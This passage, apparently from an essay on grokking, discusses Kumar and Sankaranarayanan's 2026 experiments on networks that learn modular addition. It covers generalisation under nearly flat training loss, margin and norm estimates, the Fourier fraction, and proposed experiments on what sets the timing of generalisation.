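Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, ruled out a falling training loss as what sets the time of generalisation. They trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons on 80% of the pairs for p = 31, in 20 runs, each with new starting weights and a new training set. They chose a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000 before these runs. Within it, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and the training loss varied by less than 8%, around 1.5, while accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

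The unusual optimiser takes steps of a fixed length in each layer. The hidden layer uses a version of Muon without momentum, and the output layer follows its gradient. The weights therefore keep moving at the same speed however small the gradient becomes, which avoids the slowdown that limits plain gradient descent. Deeper networks that used ordinary gradient directions with a fixed step length in their hidden layers also generalised, but their loss fell while they did so.

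The settings came from a search that used held-out accuracy, and they do not carry over to every modulus. In networks with one hidden layer and p = 47 or more, some training pairs stayed misclassified during the corresponding period. The runs show that networks can generalise while the loss is nearly constant, but not that they usually do.

A flat loss does not mean a flat normalised margin. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan do not report normalised margins for these runs, but they do report norms. Over the window, the norm of the hidden weights fell from about 130 to 58, while weight decay held the norm of the output weights at 5. The typical size of the logits fell by about a third. The network has degree 2, so these figures give rough estimates of how much the normalised margin grew:

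| Normalised by | If the raw margin stayed the same | If it shrank in line with the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of all the weights | 5.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Product of the two layers' norms | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |

The nearly constant loss makes the first column more plausible for a typical pair, but it does not determine the smallest margin, which could have behaved differently. The second row matters because the hidden weights were so much larger than the output weights. Moving a factor from one layer to the other changes the total norm without changing the function, so part of the fivefold increase only reflects a better balance between the layers. On either measure, the results are compatible with the normalised margin rising throughout the window.

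### Features first, output layer later

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also evaluated the hidden features separately from the output layer. Every 500 updates, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs, and tested it without installing it in the network. In every run, the refitted layer first reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs at the test on update 6,500. The networks themselves reached 90% more than 3,000 updates later, between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

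Part of the delay therefore arose after the features had become good enough to use. A single number for the whole network, such as its normalised margin, does not distinguish slow features from a slow output layer. However, the size of the gap depends on how the new layer is fitted. In transformers with p = 113, a new layer fitted by the same method reached 50% accuracy about 1,200 updates after the network did, but about 700 updates before it when restricted to the eight strongest frequencies.

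To track the features themselves, they measured the Fourier fraction, which is the share of the variation in the hidden activations, over all p² pairs, that depends only on a + b modulo p. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 during the window. Most of this rise came from a fall in the other variation, because the part that depends only on a + b modulo p grew by just 22 to 31% while the total fell by about four-fifths. This resembles the clean-up phase described by Nanda and colleagues more than the construction of new waves.

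Kumar and Sankaranarayanan calculate that the maximum-margin quadratic network has a Fourier fraction of 0.4. The comparison with a ReLU network is loose, but it suggests that these networks generalised long before their features looked like the maximum-margin solution.

One of their theorems describes an extreme case, with carefully constructed starting weights and p of at least 101. In the simplified run at the centre of the proof, the training logits do not change. Some hidden neurons are active only on unseen pairs, where they push the output towards wrong answers. Weight decay shrinks these neurons until the correct part of the network outweighs them, and held-out accuracy jumps from zero to 100%. The normalised training margin rises because the norm falls, but the time of the jump depends on how strongly the harmful neurons affect the unseen pairs, which cannot be determined from the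 training logits.

In the transformers, the training loss gave little indication of when the networks would generalise. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan multiplied all the logits by one trainable number, which does not change any prediction as long as it is positive. When this number slowly decreased from 2 towards 1, the training loss rose by a median of 33% while the networks generalised. Without the multiplier, the loss fell by 7 to 10% during the same improvement.

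### How to test the timing claim

An experiment to test this needs to record the normalised training margin, the weight norm, the Fourier fraction and the margins on unseen pairs in the same runs. Training a homogeneous network with the exact cross-entropy on part of the table would avoid rounding errors and doubts about how to normalise the margin. If the normalised margin sets the time of generalisation, runs with different learning rates, initialisation scales and strengths of weight decay should generalise at very different times but at roughly the same normalised margin. All runs would have to use the same training set, since its size affects how large a margin the network can reach by memorising.

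Such a pattern would still be a correlation. To test for a cause, researchers could copy a network just after it has memorised its training pairs, change one quantity in each copy, and resume training.

The norm is the easiest to change. Suppose we multiply all the weights by s, divide the logits by s^L before the softmax, multiply the learning rate by s² and divide the weight decay by s². Under plain gradient descent, the weights of the rescaled network then pass through exactly the same directions as those of the original, and both networks generalise at the same step. The norm can therefore affect timing only through the scale of the logits, the relative size of the steps or the relative strength of weight decay. An experiment that fixes or changes the norm has to control these as well.

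An experiment could change the margin by taking a copy of the network, adding memorising neurons for the few training pairs with the smallest margins, and rescaling the copy to the original norm. This should raise the normalised margin and barely change the waves. Adding the same number of memorising neurons to a second copy, but for randomly chosen training pairs, would show whether the extra neurons themselves have an effect.

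An experimenter can change the features by strengthening the main wave in each neuron's input weights, then adjusting the output weights until the training margin and the norm return to their old values. If only the copies with larger margins generalise sooner, margin growth sets the time of generalisation. Earlier generalisation only in the copies with stronger waves would mean that the margin grows alongside generalisation without controlling when it happens.
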